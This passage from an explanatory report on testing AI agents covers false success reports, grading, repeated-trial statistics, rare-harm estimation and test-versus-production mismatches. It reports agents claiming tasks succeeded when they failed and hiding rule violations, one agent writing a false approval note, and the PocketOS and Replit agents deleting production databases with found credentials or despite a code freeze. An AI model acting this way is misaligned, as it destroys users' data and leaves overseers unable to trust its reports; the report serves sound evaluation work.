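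The rate varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The rate was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in retail but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check on the phone whether the problem is fixed. That may explain the difference, but telecom is the only set of tasks in the study where the customer can do this.

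In a second dataset, the agents' reports can be counted without interpreting their language, because some AppWorld agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (76%). That rate doesn't cover all failures, because the study excluded runs that ended without an entry. The agents also used older models, such as GPT-4o.

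The study's word-frequency classifier caught far more false successes than the model judges did, and a company could use it on a live agent because it needs no answer key. The 10% of τ²-bench runs it flagged as most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, but half of the flagged runs were false alarms. It also needs retraining for each kind of work. Given one false success and one real one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 83% of the time on new tasks, but only 67% of the time when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs or the reverse. Querying the system the agent was supposed to change is more reliable when a company can do it.

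Agents also misreport their violations. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as releasing a payment that still lacked a signature. A model judge read 178 final reports from runs in which the agent broke the rule. In 60, the agent claimed to have complied. In 49, it described what it had done without calling it a violation, and in 67 it admitted the violation. The sample isn't representative, because it includes only cases where the agent broke the rule when pressed to finish but followed it when not pressed. But a manager who relied on the final reports would have missed many of these violations.

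### Grading the result or the path

Catching corrupt successes seems to require grading the agent's steps as well as the result. The simplest way is to fail any agent that departs from a fixed list of steps, but Anthropic found that this also fails valid solutions. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises against enforcing a fixed sequence of tool calls on complex tasks. Yao and colleagues graded τ-bench by its final database partly because conversations about the same task vary so much that people would otherwise have to judge each one.

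Sharma and colleagues' tool checks rules, but it also has a model predict the steps a task should take and compares the agent's steps with them. One agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flight bookings but lost points because it didn't look them up again afterwards. Sharma and colleagues defend the extra lookup by saying that tool calls can fail silently. That is a good reason to recommend it, but both cancellations in this run had worked.

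Grading only the result has the opposite fault, since it passes the agent that refunds the lamp without an identity check. If the shop recorded identity checks in its database, a full-state comparison would reveal a missing one. That works only for steps the shop's software can record by itself, so it wouldn't catch the invented 90-day rule.

People can also disagree about whether an unexpected path is valid. *Agent Evals Are Living System Tests*, a blogger's notes on Anthropic's guide, mentions a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, failing the eval as written but getting a better result for the customer. This is a fair criticism of a rigid grader, but the airline might not want its agent to help customers get around its fare rules. The airline has to decide what its policy allows before a grader can score such a run correctly.

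### Grading prohibitions instead of steps

A middle course is to grade only what must hold on any route, as *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* proposes. For the lamp refund, the eval's author could add these checks to the comparison of the database:

| Prohibition | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before the customer gives the right email address | Order of messages and tool calls | Code |
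| No refund to a card that the customer didn't pay with | Arguments of the refund call | Code |
| No statement that contradicts the returns policy | Messages and the written policy | Language model, checked against human marks |
| No claim of an action that didn't happen | Messages and tool results | Language model to find the claims, code to look for the actions |

The agent can still look up the order before or after asking for the email address, and it can word the question in any way. It fails only if it issues the refund too early.

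Code should check these prohibitions wherever it can. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compares a grader that uses code to check tool-call arguments with a model judge that reads the full transcript and the grader's source code. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the coded checks found, and giving it the server's logs didn't help. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) also uses code for violations that code can verify directly, and a model for those that need interpretation. It counts only actions that the agent carried out, so a blocked attempt isn't a violation. For a company deciding on permissions, blocked attempts are worth counting separately, because the live system may not block them.

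Unfinished-Bench grades each of its prohibitions entirely in code, by checking whether a protected item changed. Keeping the rule always leaves the task partly unfinished, so a goal check would favour the agents that broke it. Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models and varied where the rule appeared and whether the software pressed the agent to finish:

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure to finish |
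|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When the agents were under pressure to finish, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in a tool result. An eval suite that states every rule in the prompt could therefore make an agent look much more obedient than it would be in a company that keeps its rules in manuals.

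Checks on prohibitions can still miss violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes cases in which an agent breaks a policy because it can't see the facts that make the action forbidden. For example, an agent might send a file to a contractor whose contract ended yesterday. Nothing in the transcript looks wrong, so the grader needs access to the contract records. The grader also needs to use records that the agent can't change. In one Unfinished-Bench run, an agent added a false note saying that the finance chief had approved a regulatory return by email, and then submitted the return.

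Someone also has to decide which rules are prohibitions and which are only advice. Sharma and colleagues suggest marking the difference in the agent's instructions. A company can then enforce some of the prohibitions in ordinary code, as Panayotov advises. For example, it can build a refund tool that won't run until the customer gives the right email address. The agent could still tell Dana about a 90-day rule that doesn't exist, so the shop would also need an eval for what the agent says.

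## Repeated runs and rare harms

The third premise is that later runs will go like the tested ones. The shop's support agent may exchange Dana's lamp correctly on Monday and pick the wrong order on Tuesday, even with the same model, prompts and records. A team therefore needs to know how often the agent succeeds when it repeats a task, and how often serious mistakes that never came up in testing could still happen.

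### pass@k and pass^k

For repeated trials of a task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k succeed. If the support agent succeeds in 90% of trials and the trials are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%, while its pass@8 is almost exactly 100%.

A team doesn't know the agent's true success rate, so it estimates both measures from n trials, of which c succeeded:

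pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, so the second formula gives the share of possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. If the agent succeeds in 6 of 10 trials and k is 3, there are 120 possible groups. Twenty contain only successes and four contain only failures, so pass^3 is 17% and pass@3 is 97%. Cubing the observed 60% would give 22%, and on average this shortcut overestimates pass^3. The team estimates pass^k and pass@k for each task, then averages over the tasks.

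Because of that averaging, two agents with the same success rate can have very different values of pass^k:

| How the 90% average arises | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 43% | 100% |
| It always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest | 58% | 100% |
| It always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

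In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials on the retail tasks, and in all eight trials on about 25% of tasks. If every task had a 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have passed all eight trials on about 2% of them. It must have handled some tasks almost every time and others much less often. A company can have a human handle the tasks that the agent always fails, but it can't do that for failures it can't predict.

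pass@k suits work where someone can check each attempt and throw away the bad ones. For example, a coding agent can try a bug fix five times in separate copies of a project, and the tests can pick out a version that works. pass^k suits customer service, where each customer gets one attempt. For an agent that changes live records, pass@k can be badly misleading, because each failed attempt before the successful one may have charged Dana's card. El Filali and Bedar make a related point about averages: an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score looks strong.

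The choice of k is arbitrary, though, and pass^8 doesn't predict how a week of real work will go. An agent that succeeds on 99.9% of requests has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a failure. It would need to succeed on 99.995% to have a 95% chance.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of one), and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice. To measure how much results vary, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran the full set ten times at each model's usual temperature and ten times at zero, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending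 on the model and settings.

Ten runs at temperature zero still varied about as much as runs at a higher temperature, even though the model always picks the most likely token at this setting and should produce identical runs. One reason is that servers process many users' requests together, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on the load. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, so every later step built on different text. Temperature zero also lowered one model's score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold. A team that chooses this setting to get repeatable results could therefore test a weaker agent than the one it deploys.

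The same runs show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Model | Single trial | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

These models are weaker than the best commercial ones, which may be steadier. But the variation can be extreme on long jobs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in real business software, reports a task on which one model scored 0.679 out of 1 in its best run and zero in its worst, even though the harness reset the software to the same state before each run. The variation was greatest on tasks that spanned several applications, where an agent has more chances to make an early mistake.

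Simulated customers add more variation, because the model playing Dana words her request differently each time and sometimes makes mistakes. The differences in wording are useful, since real customers word their requests differently too.

### Infrastructure noise

The machines that run the eval also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company noticed this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

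The cause was how Anthropic enforced memory and processor limits. A container has a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit, and the system kills any container that exceeds the hard limit. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory could end a trial. The leaderboard's provider allowed brief overruns.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same:

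| Resources | Trials lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit at the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount made the eval more stable without making it easier. Most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because agents could use methods that needed more memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the calculation from scratch and needed much less. The memory limit therefore partly determined which model looked better.

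The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Its engineers also noticed, but didn't measure, changes in pass rates with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy and some trials then run out of time.

Repeating trials on the same machine doesn't remove this kind of error, because every trial has the same memory limit. Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit separately, and setting them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. It also advises running public coding evals on several days, and being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups match. A company with a release gate faces the same problem if it moves its suite to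 new machines between testing an agent's old and new versions.

### Princeton's measurements of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether newer models are becoming more consistent from run to run as they become more capable. If they are, run-to-run variation might soon stop mattering. The team, at Princeton, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, whose research questions require web browsing and work with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known faults. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools' data and made tool calls fail.

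Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. One component of this score, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' average outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Even an average of 0.87 implies mixed results on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks. Consistency has to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 16.7% of tasks and has a consistency of 0.80. An earlier version of the study used a formula that scored every task with mixed results as zero, which made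 agents look less consistent than they were. Four outside readers noticed the mistake, and the tracker's figures include the correction.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents handled technical faults better than reworded instructions. Rewriting neat instructions as the kind of hasty messages people type on a phone markedly reduced several models' accuracy on GAIA, though most leading models lost little on τ-bench.

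The result for technical faults may be too favourable. The published test code makes 20% of tool calls fail at first but automatically retries them up to three times, so the agent sees a fault in only about 2% of calls. The study also used just two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and ran models at temperature zero where they allowed it. The study is reasonable evidence that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee steadiness, but a company would still have to measure its own agent.

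### Error bars

Anthropic notes that teams without evals can't tell real regressions from noise. To tell them apart, a team with evals also needs to know how much its scores vary by chance. The usual measure is a 95% confidence interval, which is calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

Suppose the shop's agent passes 180 of 200 tasks, with one trial each. The standard error of a success rate p from n independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, from 86% to 94%. The team would need about 3,500 trials to narrow it to one point on either side.

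Comparing two versions is harder because both scores vary. NVIDIA's standard gate runs 100 tasks twice and blocks a change if the score falls by more than five points. If both versions have a true success rate of 90% and all the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is 3 points. The gate would then block a harmless change about one time in 20 and let through a real five-point drop about half the time. Comparing the versions task by task gives a more precise estimate, because both face the same easy and hard tasks.

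These formulas assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the shop's 200 tasks come from 20 templates, with ten versions of each that differ only in the customer's name and the product. An agent that misunderstands the rule in one template will probably fail most of its ten versions. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 tasks provide about as much evidence as 36 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from about 4 points to nearly 10. SABENCH accounts for its templates in its interval of 2.2% to 6.4%, which is about twice as wide as it would be if all the runs were independent.

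Running 20 tasks 50 times each gives a precise estimate of the success rate on those tasks, but only 20 pieces of evidence about other requests customers might make. Adding trials helps a team find out whether a change broke something on the existing tasks. To predict performance on new requests, the team needs to add different tasks.

### The rule of three

When no trial fails, the standard error formula gives an error of zero, as if 20 clean trials proved that the agent never makes a mistake. Trials usually turn up no cases of rare harms, such as refunding the wrong customer, so a team needs another way to calculate the uncertainty.

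If the agent causes a harm in a fraction p of trials, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because at any higher rate, n trials would pass without harm less than 5% of the time. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

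Suppose a busy shop's agent completes 500 tasks a day with 20 tool calls each, or 10,000 calls a day. The table shows how much harm the agent could still cause even if its trials showed none. The costs assume 36 cents per trial, which is what GPT-4.1 cost on τ-bench's airline tasks.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harm still possible at that rate | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
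| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 a day | $108 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 every 2 days | $1,080 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 20 days | $10,800 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every 5 or 6 years | $1.08 million |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be much lower or zero. But a company that has run only 300 trials cannot statistically rule out five harmful tasks a day. The target rate must be lower still when harm is counted per tool call. Even if only one call in a million does harm, an agent that makes 10,000 calls a day will do harm about once every 100 days.

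The rule also depends on conditions that eval suites often don't meet. The grader has to be able to detect the harm, and the trials have to resemble live requests and be independent of each other. If all the versions of a template pass or fail together, 300 clean trials from 20 templates count as only 20, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 14%. A team can't discard a failure and rerun the suite until it gets a clean result. With one failure in 300 trials, the upper bound is about 1.6%. If the team changes the agent to fix that failure, the earlier trials tested a different agent, so strictly the count starts again.

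### The limits of testing for rare failures

Engineers of safety-critical software reached this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that statistical testing can't establish the very low failure rates that aircraft need. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

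Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. They found that extrapolating from the way failures become rarer as engineers fix faults still needs far too much testing. The other way is to have several teams write the same program separately and compare the outputs. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million runs. But showing that failures are independent at such low rates would also take an infeasible amount of testing. The same objection applies to a company that has one language model check another's actions and multiplies their error rates, since both models may misread the same refund rule.

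A shop doesn't need failure rates as low as aviation's, and agents are easier to test in bulk than aircraft. For a harm that the shop can tolerate once every few weeks, it might be able to afford 30,000 varied trials if code can grade them. The argument matters more for harms such as deleting a customer database, where even one failure in several years may be too many. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the 1% of cases in which an otherwise safe agent causes a catastrophe.

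### Stress tests

A team can learn more from each trial by testing the situations where harm is likeliest. Suppose an agent might refund the wrong customer when two accounts share a name, and one request in 10,000 involves such accounts. Only about three of 30,000 ordinary trials would include matching names. If the team instead writes 300 varied trials with matching names and all of them are clean, the harm rate in such cases is probably below 1%. Multiplying 1% by one in 10,000 shows that wrong refunds caused by matching names probably occur in fewer than one in a million requests.

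With 300 trials, this method gives the same bound as three million ordinary trials, but only for a danger the team has thought of. It also assumes that the team knows how often the situation occurs and that its test cases resemble the real ones. The team might get the frequency from its order records, but not if the situation has never been recorded.

Software can also search for dangerous situations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that such a search can find failures that would never come up in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early.

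Researchers can also use importance sampling, which means making the model itself more likely to misbehave and then correcting the estimate for that change. If an altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as one hundredth of a harmful answer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways of estimating probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. In the small models tested, the best method was importance sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output.

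Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. To estimate the probability of harmful answers with fewer samples, they used importance sampling. They altered the models' internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected the estimates for that change. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get similar estimates, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

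At such low rates, even a small error rate in the grader can distort the results. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to 63% of requests after 10,000 attempts at each, even if every answer were safe. The grader in this study was probably more accurate than that, because it found harmful answers from another model, Olmo-3-7B, to only 17.9% of requests. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic don't have.

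### Forecasting from the worst observed cases

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast rare failures without waiting for one to occur. They measure the chance, however small, that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour. They then study how the highest of these chances grows with the number of requests, since a larger set is likely to contain a riskier request.

The method takes the ten riskiest requests in the test set, fits a line to their risks on a suitable scale and extends it. On that scale, the logarithm of the highest chance shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third at each step:

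| Number of requests | Chance of harm for the riskiest request | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

Even if a team has seen no harm in 1,000 requests, a deployment of 100,000 requests could include one with a real chance of causing harm.

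Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. For a company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds, a tenfold error could be the difference between one wrong refund a year and one a month. Still, a clean record alone wouldn't have shown which requests were riskiest or how the risk grows.

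The forecast assumes that live requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that risk keeps growing the same way beyond the range the team measured. It could miss a failure with a different cause, such as a payment system that locks an account during a refund, if no test request came close to triggering it. Customers who try to trick the agent also change their requests when one fails, which a fixed set of test requests doesn't capture.

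There is little direct evidence that these methods work for agents that change records over many steps. Angell and colleagues studied single answers. Jones and colleagues tested for actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but they used multiple-choice questions and caution that a model may behave differently in open-ended work. Estimating a tiny chance of harm for an agent could also take thousands of full trials of each task.

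Jones and colleagues suggest using their method on live traffic as well, where the forecast can be updated as new requests arrive. A shop whose agent already handles refunds could replay last month's requests in a test environment, run the riskiest ones many times and estimate how soon a serious mistake is likely. A shop about to let its agent issue refunds for the first time has no such requests to replay, so it would also need to limit the damage a single mistake can do.

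## Differences between the tested system and the one in use

The fourth premise is that the tested system is the one in use. If the shop switches its support agent to a cheaper model after testing, the mismatch is obvious. Most mismatches, such as a password in a forgotten file or a few servers with the wrong settings, are harder to see.

### The PocketOS deletion

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the fullest account of how PocketOS lost its database. Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes. It found credentials that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway.

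To do this, the agent needed a token, which works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also be used to delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single request. Nine seconds later, PocketOS had lost its production database and could no longer see its recent backups.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane asked it to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also cited an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule covers version control but not cloud storage. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible reason for a mistake even if it isn't the real one. But nobody disputes that the agent sent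 the deletion request, and Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, includes the same command in the company's account of the incident.

The next morning, customers came to pick up rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway took two days to recover the missing data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery, dated 27 April.

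Reports disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane posted on a Saturday, wrote that it had happened the previous afternoon, and described 23 April as the day before the deletion. That makes it Friday 24 April, the date Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday.

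Crane and Railway also disagree about what went wrong. Part of the dispute is about Railway's MCP server, which lets outside AI agents manage a customer's projects.

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every token has full power over the account | Narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious |
| The backups | They were in the same volume and went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps further copies off site |
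| The access route | Railway encourages agents to use this interface through its MCP server | The agent used an older route that lacked the newer safeguards |
| The missing delay | One request deleted everything, with no confirmation | Agrees, and adds that its dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion |

The recovery supports Railway's claim that copies survived, although Crane couldn't have known that when he wrote. Each side may be partly right about the token. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a token works, for example to a single project, while Crane wanted to limit what it can do. If PocketOS had created a token for its production project to manage domains there, the agent might still have been able to delete the volume.

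Some readers blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. But an agent that can read a file can use any password in it, so PocketOS had in effect given it access by accident. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* announces that volume deletions through the API, which other software uses to send Railway requests, now have the same 48-hour delay as deletions through the dashboard. Railway also delays the deletion of backups and plans to make clearer what each token permits. The delays protect a customer's data whether or not anyone has tested the agent.

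### What "We have evals for this" could have meant

Railway hasn't said publicly which evals its chief executive meant, what they tested or whether they passed. Abdelwahab's post doesn't mention the remark, so any interpretation of the remark is inference.

He most likely meant evals of the Railway Agent, an assistant built into Railway's dashboard, since this is the only agent for which Abdelwahab describes an eval harness. The assistant works with a specific set of tools and holds every destructive change until the user has reviewed it. The harness continuously tests its behaviour on real-world cases. The Railway Agent could have passed all of those tests on 24 April, with accurate graders and thousands of trials, and PocketOS would still have lost its database, because the request came from Cursor and never reached that review.

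Railway may also have tested outside agents that connect through its MCP server. Abdelwahab writes that the server offers only predefined tools, so an agent can't go rogue. That can only be true of what the agent does through the server, because a coding agent that can run commands can also contact Railway directly, as this one did.

The remark may instead have referred to tests of the API. Those would have covered the right route, but Railway had designed the API to carry out any authenticated request immediately, so a test based on that design would have counted the deletion as correct behaviour. A more useful test would delete a volume with an ordinary token and then check whether the customer can recover it. This test needs no language model, and one run would have revealed the problem.

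Testing the agent's side of the accident takes more work. The test environment would need a staging task that runs into mismatched credentials, an overly powerful token in an unrelated file, and a mock Railway API with a production volume behind it. The agent would pass if it reported the mismatch or fixed it within staging, and fail if it used the token to delete anything. Cursor or Anthropic could build such an eval, but PocketOS would have had more trouble thinking of it before the accident because nobody there knew what the token could do.

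### What has to match

A test result applies to a live agent only if eight things match closely enough between the test and live use. The table gives an example of how each could differ for the shop's support agent.

| | In the suite | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version that the team tested | A newer version, or the same one on faulty servers |
| Scaffold | Last month's prompt | A prompt that someone has since shortened |
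| Tools | A mock refund tool that always replies | A payment service that sometimes times out |
| Permissions | Refunds up to $50 | Refunds of any size |
| Credentials | A key to the test database | A key that also opens the suppliers' accounts |
| Data | 500 tidy customer accounts | Duplicate accounts and ten-year-old orders |
| Users | Simulated customers who each want one thing | People who change their minds or try to cheat |
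| Access route | The shop's exchange tool, which checks the 30-day rule | A direct connection to the database, which doesn't |

Teams can easily overlook credentials and access routes. A team usually lists the credentials it gave the agent, but the agent can also use any it finds. Access routes matter because a safeguard may cover only one of them. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, but no time to undo one made through the API.

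If an agent has a fixed set of tools, the team can list every way it could act. A coding agent usually has a command line, which lets it run almost any program installed on the machine. It can also use the permissions of any credential it can reach. Removing the delete tool from such an agent's list therefore doesn't stop it from sending a delete request some other way.

The combination of Cursor, Opus 4.6, PocketOS's project rules and that token existed only at PocketOS. Neither Anthropic nor Railway could have tested it, however carefully Anthropic tests its models and Railway tests its assistant. Only PocketOS could have, and small companies rarely have people to build evals for the coding tools they buy.

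A test system can't match production exactly, and it shouldn't use live keys, because the agent could do real damage with them. A team can use mock keys with the same permissions instead. Some mismatches are fairly safe. If the agent could issue refunds of any size in testing and misused none of them, a $50 limit in production is unlikely to make it more dangerous. But an agent that runs into a limit may look for a way around it, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials failed. A test suite should therefore include tasks in which the agent lacks a permission it needs.

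### The Replit deletion

Nine months before the PocketOS case, an agent from Replit, whose software builds apps from users' instructions, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) describes the incident, though Tianzhou's company sells software to prevent such accidents. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and written "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" in the agent's instruction file. After getting some empty query results, the agent ran a command that deleted every table, destroying, by its own count, records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

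The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. He lost about 100 hours of work but no revenue, because the app wasn't yet in commercial use.

Replit supplied both the agent and the platform, so unlike Railway, it didn't have to anticipate another company's agent. But it used one database for previews, testing and production, so an agent doing development work was acting on live records. The same command might have been harmless on a disposable test database, and the agent could have passed a test suite that used one.

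Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post quoted by NDTV (2025). The company began separating development and production databases automatically that weekend. It also improved its restore system and started work on a mode in which the agent can help users plan changes but cannot make them.

A mode that restricts an agent protects users only if the scaffold enforces it. Crane cites an earlier failure of Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. By his account, in December 2025 an agent deleted files and terminated running programs after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. An eval suite run with the limits working would have tested a safer product than the one this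 user had.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

A single incident is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen, but working out how often it happens also requires a count of uses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records one outage and the harm it did. Suppose such a monitor collected 20 similar deletions in a year. If agents had been able to reach production databases in a million sessions that year, the rate would be one deletion per 50,000 sessions. With a billion sessions, it would be one per 50 million.

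The number of incidents is uncertain too. A company that restores its data has little reason to tell anyone, so many deletions may never appear in a public record. A dramatic case can appear several times. The AI Incident Database lists the Cyber Security News article and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) as separate reports of the same incident, so a count of reports would include PocketOS twice. Early accounts can also overstate the damage. The OECD entry mentions significant data loss, but Railway later recovered the data.

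A platform like Railway or Cursor could calculate the rate of mistaken database deletions for its own product, because it can count both sessions and deletions. It would still have to decide which deletions were mistakes, since many users delete databases on purpose.

### Regressions that passed the checks

Some agent failures, such as deleting a database, are obvious. But an agent can also get slightly worse after a change that passed every check, and finding the cause may take weeks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describe such cases in unusual detail.

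| Change | In use | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, new training update | 24–29 April 2025 | Flattery, and support for angry or impulsive ideas |
| Claude, requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 18 September 2025 | Worse answers for some people and normal ones for others |
| Claude, misconfigured servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
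| Claude, faulty choice of tokens | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Poor answers that came and went |
| Claude Code, lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Less intelligent work |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Claude Code, limits on the length of replies | 16–20 April 2026 | Worse code |

GPT-4o was a chatbot in this case, not an agent, but OpenAI put it through the kind of release process that companies also use for agents. Its offline evals generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test users liked it.

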